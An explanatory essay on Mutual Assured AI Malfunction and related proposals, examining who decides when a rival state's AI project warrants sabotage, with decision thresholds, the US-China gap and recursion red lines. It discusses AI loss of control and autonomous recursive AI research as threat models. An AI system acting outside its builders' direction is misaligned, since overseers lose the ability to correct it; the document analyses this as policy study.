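# Who decides which rival AI project is dangerous enough to sabotage

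## The decision and its four parts

Sabotage-based deterrence means discouraging a rival from pursuing a project by threatening to disable it. Some strategists now apply the idea to superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a prominent version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Any such scheme requires someone to judge which projects are dangerous enough to attack, and the governments best able to attack have AI industries of their own.

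In a hypothetical case, the intelligence service of one AI power reports that a large data center in a rival country may be running AI research without human researchers. Power use at the site has doubled since the spring. An informant says that most of the research staff moved to other work in August, yet new versions of the company's model keep appearing. The service rates its conclusion as only likely, and says it could damage the cooling system remotely within the week. The head of government must decide whether to order the sabotage.

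The service suspects an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research and development in which AIs design the next generation without people. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which its owner then copies 10,000 times. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, they point out, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They consider loss of control the likely outcome of a recursion at full speed. The speedup figures are hypothetical, but a speedup of that size would explain why a leader might feel unable to wait for a better report.

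### Facts, threshold, authority, review

The order to strike contains four judgments: what the project is doing (the facts), how much of that is too much (the threshold), who may order action (authority), and who checks the judgment afterwards (review). When American police search a house, these jobs usually fall to different people. An officer swears to the facts, the Constitution sets the threshold at probable cause, a judge signs the warrant, and a later court can throw out the evidence if the officer misled the judge. In the data-center case, one government may do all four jobs, possibly in one building and in one week.

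Outsiders have trouble finding out what a data center is doing, because satellites can photograph the buildings but not the software running inside. Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that the term "data center" covers facilities for everyday cloud services and facilities for training and running AI, and that some sites do both. If power use is the only evidence, a recursion might look much like an ordinary training run or a busy month of customer traffic. To tell them apart, an intelligence service needs the code, the work logs or a source inside.

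Even if the service knew exactly who did what, someone would still have to decide what counts as autonomous research. Suppose AIs write nine-tenths of a project's code and propose most of its experiments, while four people approve each run. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a recursion from today's AI-assisted research, but states have no agreed test for when one becomes the other. The Manhattan Project faced a simpler version of this problem. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, its scientists feared that the first atomic device might ignite the atmosphere, and Robert Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton what probability would be acceptable. Compton said three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. The scientists could calculate the risk, but the acceptable level was Compton's choice, and he was a senior figure in the project he was judging.

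Authority has a domestic side and an international one. Domestic law might let a president order a covert operation alone, or it might require the president to tell legislators. It might also treat stealing files differently from firing a missile at a power plant. Internationally, the question is what right one state has to damage property in another, and the attacking state's president cannot settle that by approving the operation.

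Governments can easily skip the review, because covert operations have few witnesses and the attack may destroy the servers that would show whether the suspicion was correct. Nobody can know what a project stopped halfway would have become. It might have caused a catastrophe two years later or produced harmless office software. A reviewer can still check whether the evidence available at the time supported the order and whether anyone had argued against it.

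### Acting early and judging one's own case

Preemptive action answers an attack that is about to happen, as when someone grabs the arm of a man swinging a bottle. It calls for signs of an attack under way. Preventive action relies on a forecast, because it removes a capability that might be dangerous later. An example is slashing a neighbor's tires because the neighbor drinks and may one day drive drunk.

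Sabotage of an unfinished AI project is almost always preventive, since nobody has yet used the system against anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues call it preventive in their abstract, although they also write of "preemptive attack" on a superintelligence project. The argument for not separating prevention from preemption is that if a recursion moves fast enough, a state that waits for signs of an attack may no longer be able to respond. But this argument has no obvious stopping point, since it would also justify attacking the chip shipment before the data center opened, and the chip factory before that.

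A rule is self-judging when the party that wants to act under it also decides whether it applies. In club tennis without an umpire, for example, each player calls the balls on their own side of the net. This works tolerably well because the opponent can often see the line too, and because habitual cheats run out of partners. These checks are weaker for a rule that lets a state disable any AI project posing an unacceptable risk. The state invoking the rule may keep its evidence secret, and with only two powers near the front of AI, neither can replace a dishonest rival with another.

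The decision can be wrong in two ways: a false alarm judges a harmless project dangerous, and a missed danger judges a dangerous project harmless. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other, as when someone makes a smoke detector less sensitive so that burnt toast won't set it off. As an invented example, suppose that 5 of 100 suspicious data centers are really running a recursion, and that the service recognizes nine in ten of the real cases but wrongly flags one in ten of the others. On average it will flag 14 sites, of which 4.5 are real cases and 9.5 are not. About two in three flagged sites are therefore innocent, even though the service classifies 90 percent of all sites correctly.

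Whether to strike on such odds depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the project is dangerous, *M* the net harm that a justified strike averts, and *F* the harm of a mistaken strike, both as the striking state counts them. (It may not count the foreign hospital whose records sat on the same servers.) On these terms a strike pays when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

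*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If *M* is ten times *F*, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9 percent. A flagged site has a one-in-three chance of being real, which is well above that. If *M* is human extinction, the threshold is so low that almost any suspicion exceeds it.

A competitor has one more term to add. Wrecking a rival's best data center brings some benefit *B* whether or not the project was dangerous, so the condition becomes

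*p* > (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *M*).

If *B* is half of *F*, the threshold drops to about 4.5 percent. If *B* is larger than *F*, the attacker gains by striking even a project that everybody knows is harmless. This doesn't require bad faith, because officials can honestly fear a project that their country would also gain from destroying, and they may be unable to tell which motive led them to act. The prospect of retaliation raises *F*, which raises the threshold.

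Legitimacy is the standing of a decision in the eyes of those it binds. Some of it comes from good results and some from fair procedure, and a decision can have one without the other. A teacher who fails a pupil for cheating without hearing the pupil's side may have caught the right person and still lose the trust of the class. A government that strikes alone may have stopped a real danger, but other governments see a powerful state destroying a competitor's investment. The government will struggle to appeal to the result, because it is rarely clear what a stopped project would have become, so most of its legitimacy has to come from fair procedure. But procedure takes time. If a project is advancing at ten times the normal rate, a month of consultation gives the builder ten months of ordinary progress, so anyone who wants outside judgment before a strike has to explain how it could arrive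 quickly enough.

### Two meanings of "destabilizing"

The word "destabilizing", applied to an AI project, covers two different dangers, loss of control and strategic monopoly. Loss of control means an AI system acts outside the direction of the people or state that built it. Strategic monopoly means one state can impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI might produce a monopoly by, for example, revealing the location of nuclear submarines or making a missile defense good enough to block retaliation. They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", where a state could subdue its adversaries, perhaps with a cyberweapon against their infrastructure, while their nuclear deterrents still worked.

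Loss of control threatens everyone, including the builder, while a monopoly threatens only the builder's rivals and may be the builder's goal. So a government that fears loss of control can try showing the builder its evidence before resorting to sabotage. The builder has its own reasons to listen, although it may accept more risk than its rival would. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in a race could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Evidence is much less useful against a monopoly, because proof that a project is about to succeed gives its owner a reason to continue.

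Safety work that improves control over an AI makes an accident less likely, but a state that wants to dominate others with AI also needs that control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's survival is at risk whether the builder loses control of a powerful AI or keeps it. If they are right, safety engineering alone cannot fully reassure the rival, and the builder would need to offer something else, such as limits on what it does with the system.

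An intelligence recursion raises fears of both lost control and monopoly, so officials can easily cite one while acting on the other. One partial check is what the accusing state permits at home. If it objects to unattended AI research because the research could escape control, it should object to the same practice in its own laboratories. A government that fears a rival's monopoly can permit its own research without contradiction, but it is then defending its competitive position and can't claim to be acting for everybody.

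### The United States and China in late 2026

How plausible a monopoly looks depends on who is ahead and by how much. The usual estimates put the United States about six to nine months ahead. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025. Dan Wang, writing in November 2026 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the lead at six to nine months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a more recent Epoch estimate of six to seven months for one pair of models and warns that the gap could reach nine months as the United States tightens access to chips.

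Some Chinese accounts make the race look much closer. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap in October at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Such percentages depend heavily on the test. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Tom's Hardware lists the best American model at 65 points and the best Chinese one at 47, about 28 percent lower. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported a still larger gap in a British-American test in July, with the Chinese model Kimi K3 scoring 32.2 percent against an average of 76.2 for top American models. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 was third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap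 with US* (2026).

The gap in computing capacity is wider and probably harder to close. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

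If using AI to do AI research let the trailing state alone advance at ten times the normal rate, it could close a seven-month gap in a little over three weeks. It would need enough chips to run thousands of automated researchers, and China's shortage of compute is a good reason to doubt that it has them. But the arithmetic helps explain why American officials may never feel far enough ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian recalls asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, the officials in office at the time decide by feel when a Chinese project counts as a monopoly threat.

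As of mid-November 2026, there appears to be no public case of a state shown to have sabotaged a rival's frontier AI project, meaning one that builds the most capable models of its day. States have, however, attacked data centers in wartime. Iranian drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates in March and damaged another in Bahrain, and in October Ukrainian drones took out three belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company. In his account for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race because Russia is far behind. He describes them as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, which is different from attacking Yandex because of what its AI might become.

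Other recent disputes concern theft. In September, American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from US models. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" after the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in a conference room. Clayton did not attribute that case to a state. Such spying can provide the facts for a later decision to sabotage a project, but does not itself disable one.

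The lack of a public case is weak evidence that no sabotage has taken place. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which makes it easier for an attacker to corrupt the data or the software unnoticed. A laboratory whose new model came out worse than expected might blame an ordinary bug, whether or not sabotage was the cause.

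## The 2025 proposal to deter AI dominance by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI laboratories. Besides sabotage, they propose keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and having states strengthen their own economies and militaries with AI.

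Hendrycks and colleagues predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence, whether or not anyone advises them to. They recommend that governments accept this and make the sabotage safer, by discussing in advance what they would attack and by not making their own projects too hard to attack. Readers have sometimes confused the prediction with the recommendation.

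### From espionage to missiles

The prediction behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that governments will sabotage rival AI projects to prevent the two dangers described earlier, loss of control and strategic monopoly. A government that believes a rival's project will lead to one or the other has little reason to wait before acting.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a government to start with espionage, to find out what the project is doing and where it is weak. The next step is covert sabotage. A blackmailed employee might tamper with the training data, or hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished model is mediocre. If that fails, the government can attack openly, for example by hacking a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant. The last two steps are missile strikes on data centers, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary,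 and then threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The builder can't easily put its project out of saboteurs' reach. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier data centers would be very hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. They also describe security at most laboratories as lax and the supply chain for the best chips as fragile. Fixing all this would take time and money that the builder would rather spend on AI.

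Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that an action would fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that retaliation would follow. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment, whereas most of the steps in the MAIM ladder are denial: the builder holds back because rivals will wreck the project before it is finished. Denial therefore depends on the sabotage working. David Abecassis wrote *Refining MAIM* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. He reports that sabotage is common in the tabletop exercises he has seen and slows both sides down, but he has yet to see it stop AI development. He admits that this is a small sample. If he is right, a state determined to stop its rival will end up near the top of the ladder, threatening targets outside AI.

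Several recommendations are meant to protect ordinary AI services from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centers built in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so a government need not rely only on spies when it decides whether to attack. Because a human inspector might leak trade secrets, they suggest using an AI instead. It would read the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating a destabilizing model. They call this idea speculative.

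Such a verifier would help with the facts, but the two governments would have to jointly define "destabilizing" before it could check the code. They would also have to agree on who builds it, since neither would trust software from the other's laboratories. Abecassis argues that the demand for inspections is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack a project for crossing a line unless it can see whether the project has crossed it, and it can't see that without inspections. He says a state could escape this by threatening something other than dangerous AI projects until its rival allows inspections, but rivals would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

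### Any rival can be the judge

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect to lose its AI project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk." This is a plausible prediction of how frightened governments behave, whether or not the rival's belief is correct. But it also describes how the deterrent would work in practice. The rival's own spies would establish the facts, with help from any inspections it had secured, and its leaders would decide what risk is unacceptable and authorize the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose no body to review the decision afterwards, so the only check is the victim's power to hit back.

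The word "any" makes false alarms more likely. Suppose three states can sabotage a harmless project, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. With five states it is about 41 percent. The true figures would probably be lower, because intelligence services read the same news and make some of the same mistakes. Even so, a single badly informed or unusually nervous government could attack a project that all the others would have left alone.

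### Why a safer project is still a target

Safety work alone cannot fully reassure a rival that fears both an accident and a monopoly. How much it helps depends on how much the rival fears an accident compared with the builder's success.

Let *c* be the chance that the builder loses control, and *L* the harm to the rival if that happens. Let *d* be the chance that a builder who keeps control goes on to dominate the rival, and *D* the harm of being dominated. The rival's expected harm is then

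*cL* + (1 − *c*)*dD*.

Safety work lowers *c*, the chance of losing control. Suppose *c* is 20 percent and the rival counts loss of control and domination as equally bad, at 100 points each. If the rival sees a 30 percent chance that a builder in control would dominate it, its expected harm is 20 + 24 = 44 points. Perfect control would lower that to 30 points, leaving about two-thirds of the expected harm. If the rival is certain that a builder in control would dominate it, the total is 100 points with or without the safety work, so the work does not reduce the threat to the rival.

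Hendrycks and colleagues give no such numbers, but their argument is strongest when *d* is close to one. Hendrycks and Khoja defend a high value by arguing that states can't trust each other with so much power. They say an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise think preventive war is especially plausible when a rival cannot credibly promise not to dominate. So a builder that wants to avoid sabotage should work on *d* as well as *c*.

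It isn't obvious how a state could make a binding promise not to use overwhelming AI power against its rivals. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over artificial superintelligence (ASI), Delaney considers whether the United States could write into its AI's specification that the system must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a constraint, and he finds it hard to imagine any promise that would still bind a state after it had gained overwhelming power. He allows that such a state might leave its rivals alone because subduing them would be costly and would disrupt trade.

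The value of *d* also depends on how far ahead the builder is. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence must lead to domination. They argue that China might stay only a few months behind throughout, or steal the American model, and that well-protected nuclear forces might deter even a superintelligent adversary. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

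Both sides are arguing about the gap between states, so whether a project is "destabilizing" depends partly on what rival states have. China might find an American model intolerable in March and acceptable in October, after building or stealing its equal, even if the American project had not changed. An inspector who knew everything about one laboratory would still need to know how advanced its foreign rivals were. A state with no frontier laboratory of its own, such as Russia, might find every advanced project destabilizing.

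### Multipolar balance or American advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan the "Multipolar Strategy" and define MAIM as a response to *any* state's bid for dominance. The week they released it, they presented the idea to general readers in TIME. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes MAIM as "designed to maintain strategic advantage" and to restrict rivals' ambitions. It recommends that the United States make clear that "any rival destabilizing AI project" will provoke retaliation, expand its cyberattack capability, and monitor adversaries' AI programs more closely.

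The article predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond to an American project much as Washington would respond to a Chinese one, but it offers advice only to Washington. The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy affiliate, promoted the paper in similar terms, urging policymakers to adopt the strategy "to ensure U.S. leadership", among other goals.

Some of this is probably salesmanship, since anyone pitching a policy to Americans has to say how it benefits America. A country can also want to lead in AI without wanting to rule the world with it. But the two aims conflict when an American company is the one approaching superintelligence. Its data centers are a proper target if sabotage is meant to stop anyone from dominating, but should be protected if sabotage is meant to maintain American advantage. Officials could also order an attack on a Chinese laboratory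 to maintain that advantage and defend it as a way to preserve balance, and an outsider couldn't tell the real motive from the attack alone.

The strongest state would have more discretion even if its officials were fair-minded. In the previous section's example, a strike was worthwhile if the chance that the project was dangerous exceeded 9 percent, because a mistaken strike did a tenth as much harm as a justified one averted. For a weaker state, retaliation might raise that fraction to half, which would raise the threshold to 33 percent. The stronger state could therefore act on much weaker evidence while following the same rule.

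A strong state may also be able to avoid being a target. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could do this by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI, hardening its data centers and making its progress hard to assess. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney call the American strategy risky, but think it may be no riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. They also think the United States may not want to give up a possible bid for dominance. If the United States took this course, deterrence would no longer be mutual, because Washington could threaten Chinese projects while protecting its own.

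The country with better weapons may not have better information about its rival. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that Chinese spies may currently have an easier task than American ones. The United States has at least a dozen frontier laboratories, many of them poorly secured, while China's leading firms work closely with a state that watches its citizens. Chinese firms release many of their models openly, which partly offsets the American disadvantage. If Arnold is right, the United States is poorly placed to judge which projects are dangerous, because it is relatively likely to be wrong and would suffer little if it were.

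Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, thinks neither power could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. His judgment, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, applies more to open attacks than to a quiet operation against one training run.

### China as the saboteur

The arrangement may also favor the weaker side, since wrecking a project takes less skill than building one. In his review, Delaney treats the United States as the builder and China as the saboteur, because the United States leads in AI. He says the roles could be reversed, and that Russia, which has little other hope of competing, may have more reason for sabotage than China.

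He breaks the argument into claims and gives each a rough probability. He sees a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China will launch attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these, he estimates a chance of about 25 percent that MAIM correctly describes what will happen.

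The remaining 75 percent includes some outcomes in which China attacks. On Delaney's numbers, there is a 42 percent chance that China carries out damaging attacks (0.7 × 0.6), made up of the 25 percent in which the United States backs down and about 17 percent in which it does not. When the veto is used, it therefore fails about two times in five, and failure means that two nuclear powers are in an escalating fight over data centers.

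These figures are one careful person's guesses, and some readers of the review thought they were too low while others thought they were too high. One reader put the chance that China would be afraid enough to resort to sabotage at 90 percent and the chance of low-level sabotage at 95 percent, and ended up near 60 percent for a mild form of MAIM. Another thought 70 percent was much too high for the opening claim, arguing that elderly party leaders might find the idea outlandish and could always find a confident technology executive to tell them China was only slightly behind.

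Delaney adds that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but would have more reason to negotiate if China offered to slow down as well. That offer would be a costly signal, an act that reveals a state's motive because a state with a different motive would be unwilling to do it. A government that only wanted to win the race would not give up its own best project. The same test could apply to the United States, which would find it hard to pass while following the TIME article's formula of maintaining strategic advantage.

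### The missing threshold

Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI with nuclear deterrence, where the trigger for retaliation is usually obvious. A launched missile is visible, and everyone knows that it calls for a response. AI capability grows gradually, which creates a problem they call "salami slicing". A company might let AIs run half of its experiments unattended this month, 55 percent next month and 60 percent the month after. Each step looks too small to start a war over, but the company eventually reaches a level of automation that its rival would never have accepted in one jump.

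Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had raised a similar objection. They saw no obvious threshold for launching an attack, and thought each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr has since proposed mutual restraint and resilience instead. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, with no single moment that offers a chance of complete dominance. That would make sabotage less necessary, but also make the threshold even harder to identify.

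Abecassis draws on general deterrence theory to list seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the activity that will trigger a response. The builder must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor the line, and both must understand where it is. The rest concern whether the threat is believable and severe enough, and whether the prospect of harm influences the builder at all. He thinks MAIM fails mainly on the red line.

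He finds an intelligence recursion difficult to use as the line because it comes so late. Once AIs can do AI research by themselves, a rival may have very little time to notice and respond. But an earlier line based on capabilities is hard to draw, because a model trained to be good at ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Foreign spies have to guess at capabilities from the outside, and even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Developers can also improve a finished model later with better tools and further training.

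Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or at large concentrations of computing power, because inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can judge a research program. But a line there would stop many useful and harmless projects, and it would push sabotage from data centers toward chip factories, as the previous section described. He acknowledges that his alternative would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

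Counting chips can also mislead analysts. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it is racing toward superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. He also imagines them making the opposite mistake, counting every chip but missing a new model design that needs far fewer. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American officials and developers in January 2025 partly because the company had achieved so much with modest resources. Arnold would like intelligence services to follow algorithms, talent and energy as well, but he doubts that they could keep up even with a perfect list of what to track.

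His most worrying scenario could happen without a breakthrough. Each side thinks the other will attack if it believes superintelligence is close. Each therefore has a reason to attack first and knows the other is reasoning the same way. A false report that one side was nearly finished could start a conflict even if both governments doubted it, because each would have to consider what the other might do if it believed the report.

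### Self-defense, ambiguity and the reply to critics

Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge several of these dangers but blame them on the race. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened states toward early attacks even if nobody had ever proposed MAIM, and that discussing the ladder in advance should make such attacks less likely. This is a fair reply to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world that may not be available. It is less convincing where their advice would change behavior. For example, they expect norms to become more accepting of sabotage against superintelligence projects, and a government would then face fewer consequences for attacking the wrong one.

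The RAND critics called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the aggressor is the state seeking total dominance, and its rival is only trying to preserve a balance. They also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

The claim of self-defense is hard to dismiss if a rival really is bidding for complete power, but that is the fact in dispute. The attacker itself decides that the project is a bid for dominance and bases its claimed right to attack on that decision, so the claim can be no stronger than the attacker's evidence and the threshold it applies. Builders do not always describe their work as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on how a temporary AI lead could become a durable advantage, and they say most frontier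 AI companies are planning for a recursion. Chinese officials could quote the same American executives to justify their own attack as self-defense.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a deterrent can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave. Delaney similarly points out that nobody has spelled out what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if there were no risk of that.

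These examples show that vagueness can deter, but they are less helpful on who should interpret the vague rule. When a driver and an injured pedestrian disagree about what was reasonable, a court decides. When a cyberattack blacks out a city or a jet crosses a border, both governments can usually see that something has happened, and the uncertainty is about how severe an event must be to bring a response. With an AI project, the two sides may disagree about whether anything has happened.

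Hendrycks and Khoja want the threshold for sabotage to become clearer eventually. They reject "AGI" as that threshold because people mean such different things by it. They expect governments to clarify their limits in talks and, if the talks fail, early and mild sabotage to show the builder that it has gone too far. But they also say that MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked. General fear of sabotage might discourage a builder without that knowledge, but a laboratory that can't tell an attack from a software bug, or a Chinese attack from a Russian one, hasn't learned which of its activities to stop.

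The MAIM proposal also suggests that a builder confirms its hostile intentions if it hardens its project and ignores demands for transparency. Relying on this evidence is risky, because a laboratory might harden its systems to keep out criminals, and a government might do so because it fears a mistaken attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend reducing the danger of conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Under MAIM, a state that followed their advice would look more hostile than one with careless security.

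### Who would cross the recursion line first

Hendrycks and Khoja's best candidate for a red line remains the recursion. They say disruption would "clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation with full autonomy. Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months and to be visible to outsiders, which would leave time to act. This line is at least more specific than "superintelligence" because it refers to something a laboratory does, but a rival would still need a way to tell how close a laboratory was to crossing it.

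Suppose an American laboratory reports that its AIs led a quarter of its research in the past month, up from almost none six months earlier. People still supervise the work, so the laboratory has not crossed the line Hendrycks and colleagues define. A rival might reasonably worry about the trend, but it would be relying on the laboratory's own count, which the laboratory may have used its AIs to produce.

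The percentage is also a poor guide to how much time a rival has left. Suppose, very roughly, that AIs do a share *s* of the work instantly while people do the rest at the old speed. The project can then go at most 1/(1 − *s*) times faster, which is about 1.33 times at a share of 25 percent, 5 times at 80 percent, 10 times at 90 percent, and 100 times at 99 percent. Real research is messier, since AIs take time too and people can reorganize their work around them. Still, the calculation gives some support to Abecassis's worry that a recursion is a late place to draw the line. The share could climb steadily for a year with modest effects, and most of the acceleration would come in the last few percentage points.

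Judging by public evidence, the first project to cross the recursion line would probably be American, since the United States leads in both models and computing capacity. If a recursion in a rival state clearly warrants disruption, China may be the first government with a claim to act, and the targets may be data centers belonging to Anthropic or OpenAI. An American official who wants to use the recursion line against China would have to accept that it also applies to American projects.

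Verification would be difficult even for a government acting in good faith. The figure in the example depends on how the laboratory decides whether an AI "led" a piece of work, and an outsider would need the research logs to check it. A company looking for investors has a reason to overstate how much of its research is automated. If it thought a high figure might attract sabotage, it would have a reason to understate it, or to keep a few employees approving experiments they no longer understood. Beijing could try to steal the logs, but Arnold points out that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to separate from spying to copy it. Logs detailed enough to prove that a laboratory had automated its research would probably show a competitor how to do the same.

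## How Washington might judge a Chinese AGI project

American strategists have begun to discuss when the United States should stop a Chinese AI project by force. A prominent example is Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can reach human performance across a wide variety of tasks. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, so a government that used it as a trigger would probably act sooner and against more projects.

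Stokes asks what the United States and China would do if AGI were imminent or already existed. He makes no forecast, although some reporters wrote that he considers AGI inevitable.

### Four phases of a race

Stokes divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. Sabotage in the second phase might keep the leader from finishing. In the third, it would mean attacking a working system that the owner could use to defend itself or hit back. In the fourth, there would be no monopoly left to prevent.

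Stokes warns that the phases may blur together if AGI doesn't arrive at one moment or if outsiders can't see it arrive. An American president might then think China was about to build AGI when it was still two years away, or when it had already built it a month earlier.

Stokes also argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The owner would have to find valuable tasks that the AI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes that would be unworkable. For example, if an AI designed a better submarine, the country would still need a shipyard to build it. Stokes lists five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries, some of which could leave the owner weaker: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new weapons, loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad.

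This finding weakens the case for striking a project that is about to reach AGI. If turning AGI into power takes years, a rival has time to copy the system, build its own or negotiate. The political scientist James Fearon goes further in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He doubts that AGI would let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike or reliably block its missiles. Nobody could test such a plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random.

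Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A president who wrongly thinks China is about to neutralize American nuclear weapons may order the same attack as one who is right. Even if AGI would "not automatically" bring dominance, it still might, and a president who waits to see whether China can turn AGI into power may find that sabotage no longer works.

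### What the agencies would need

Two of Stokes's recommendations directly concern the decision to strike. He wants the government to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and to run an exercise on when and how Washington might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. An exercise falls far short of an order to attack, and CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China for discussing AGI. Stokes wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first.

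His options for intervention include force. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him on infiltrating a data center or attacking it with hackers, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He puts bombs and missiles last, as the most dangerous option.

At an online event after publication, Stokes said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, should study such scenarios. He wants Washington to start assessing what intelligence it would need to justify increasingly aggressive measures, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*.

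Officials who settle on a standard of evidence before they have a target are less able to bend it to fit one. But a list of the evidence needed to justify an attack can also bias analysts, who may find three more items if they know their superiors want them. The agencies could guard against this by also writing down what evidence would rule an attack out. For example, if they decided in advance that a data center serving mostly ordinary customers was not a target, they would have to look for those customers as well as for secret research.

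### The same argument in Beijing

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* objects that, by the same reasoning, China could bomb American data centers to protect itself, since the United States might also use AGI against China. Stokes's wording fits this case, because he describes how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems, and China is the laggard in late 2026.

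One defense is that Stokes is advising a single government, and planning how it could stop a rival does not endorse the rival's plan to do the same. This defense works as long as the United States claims only to be pursuing its own interests. But once Washington asks its allies to accept the strike as legitimate self-defense, it needs a reason that would hold for other countries too.

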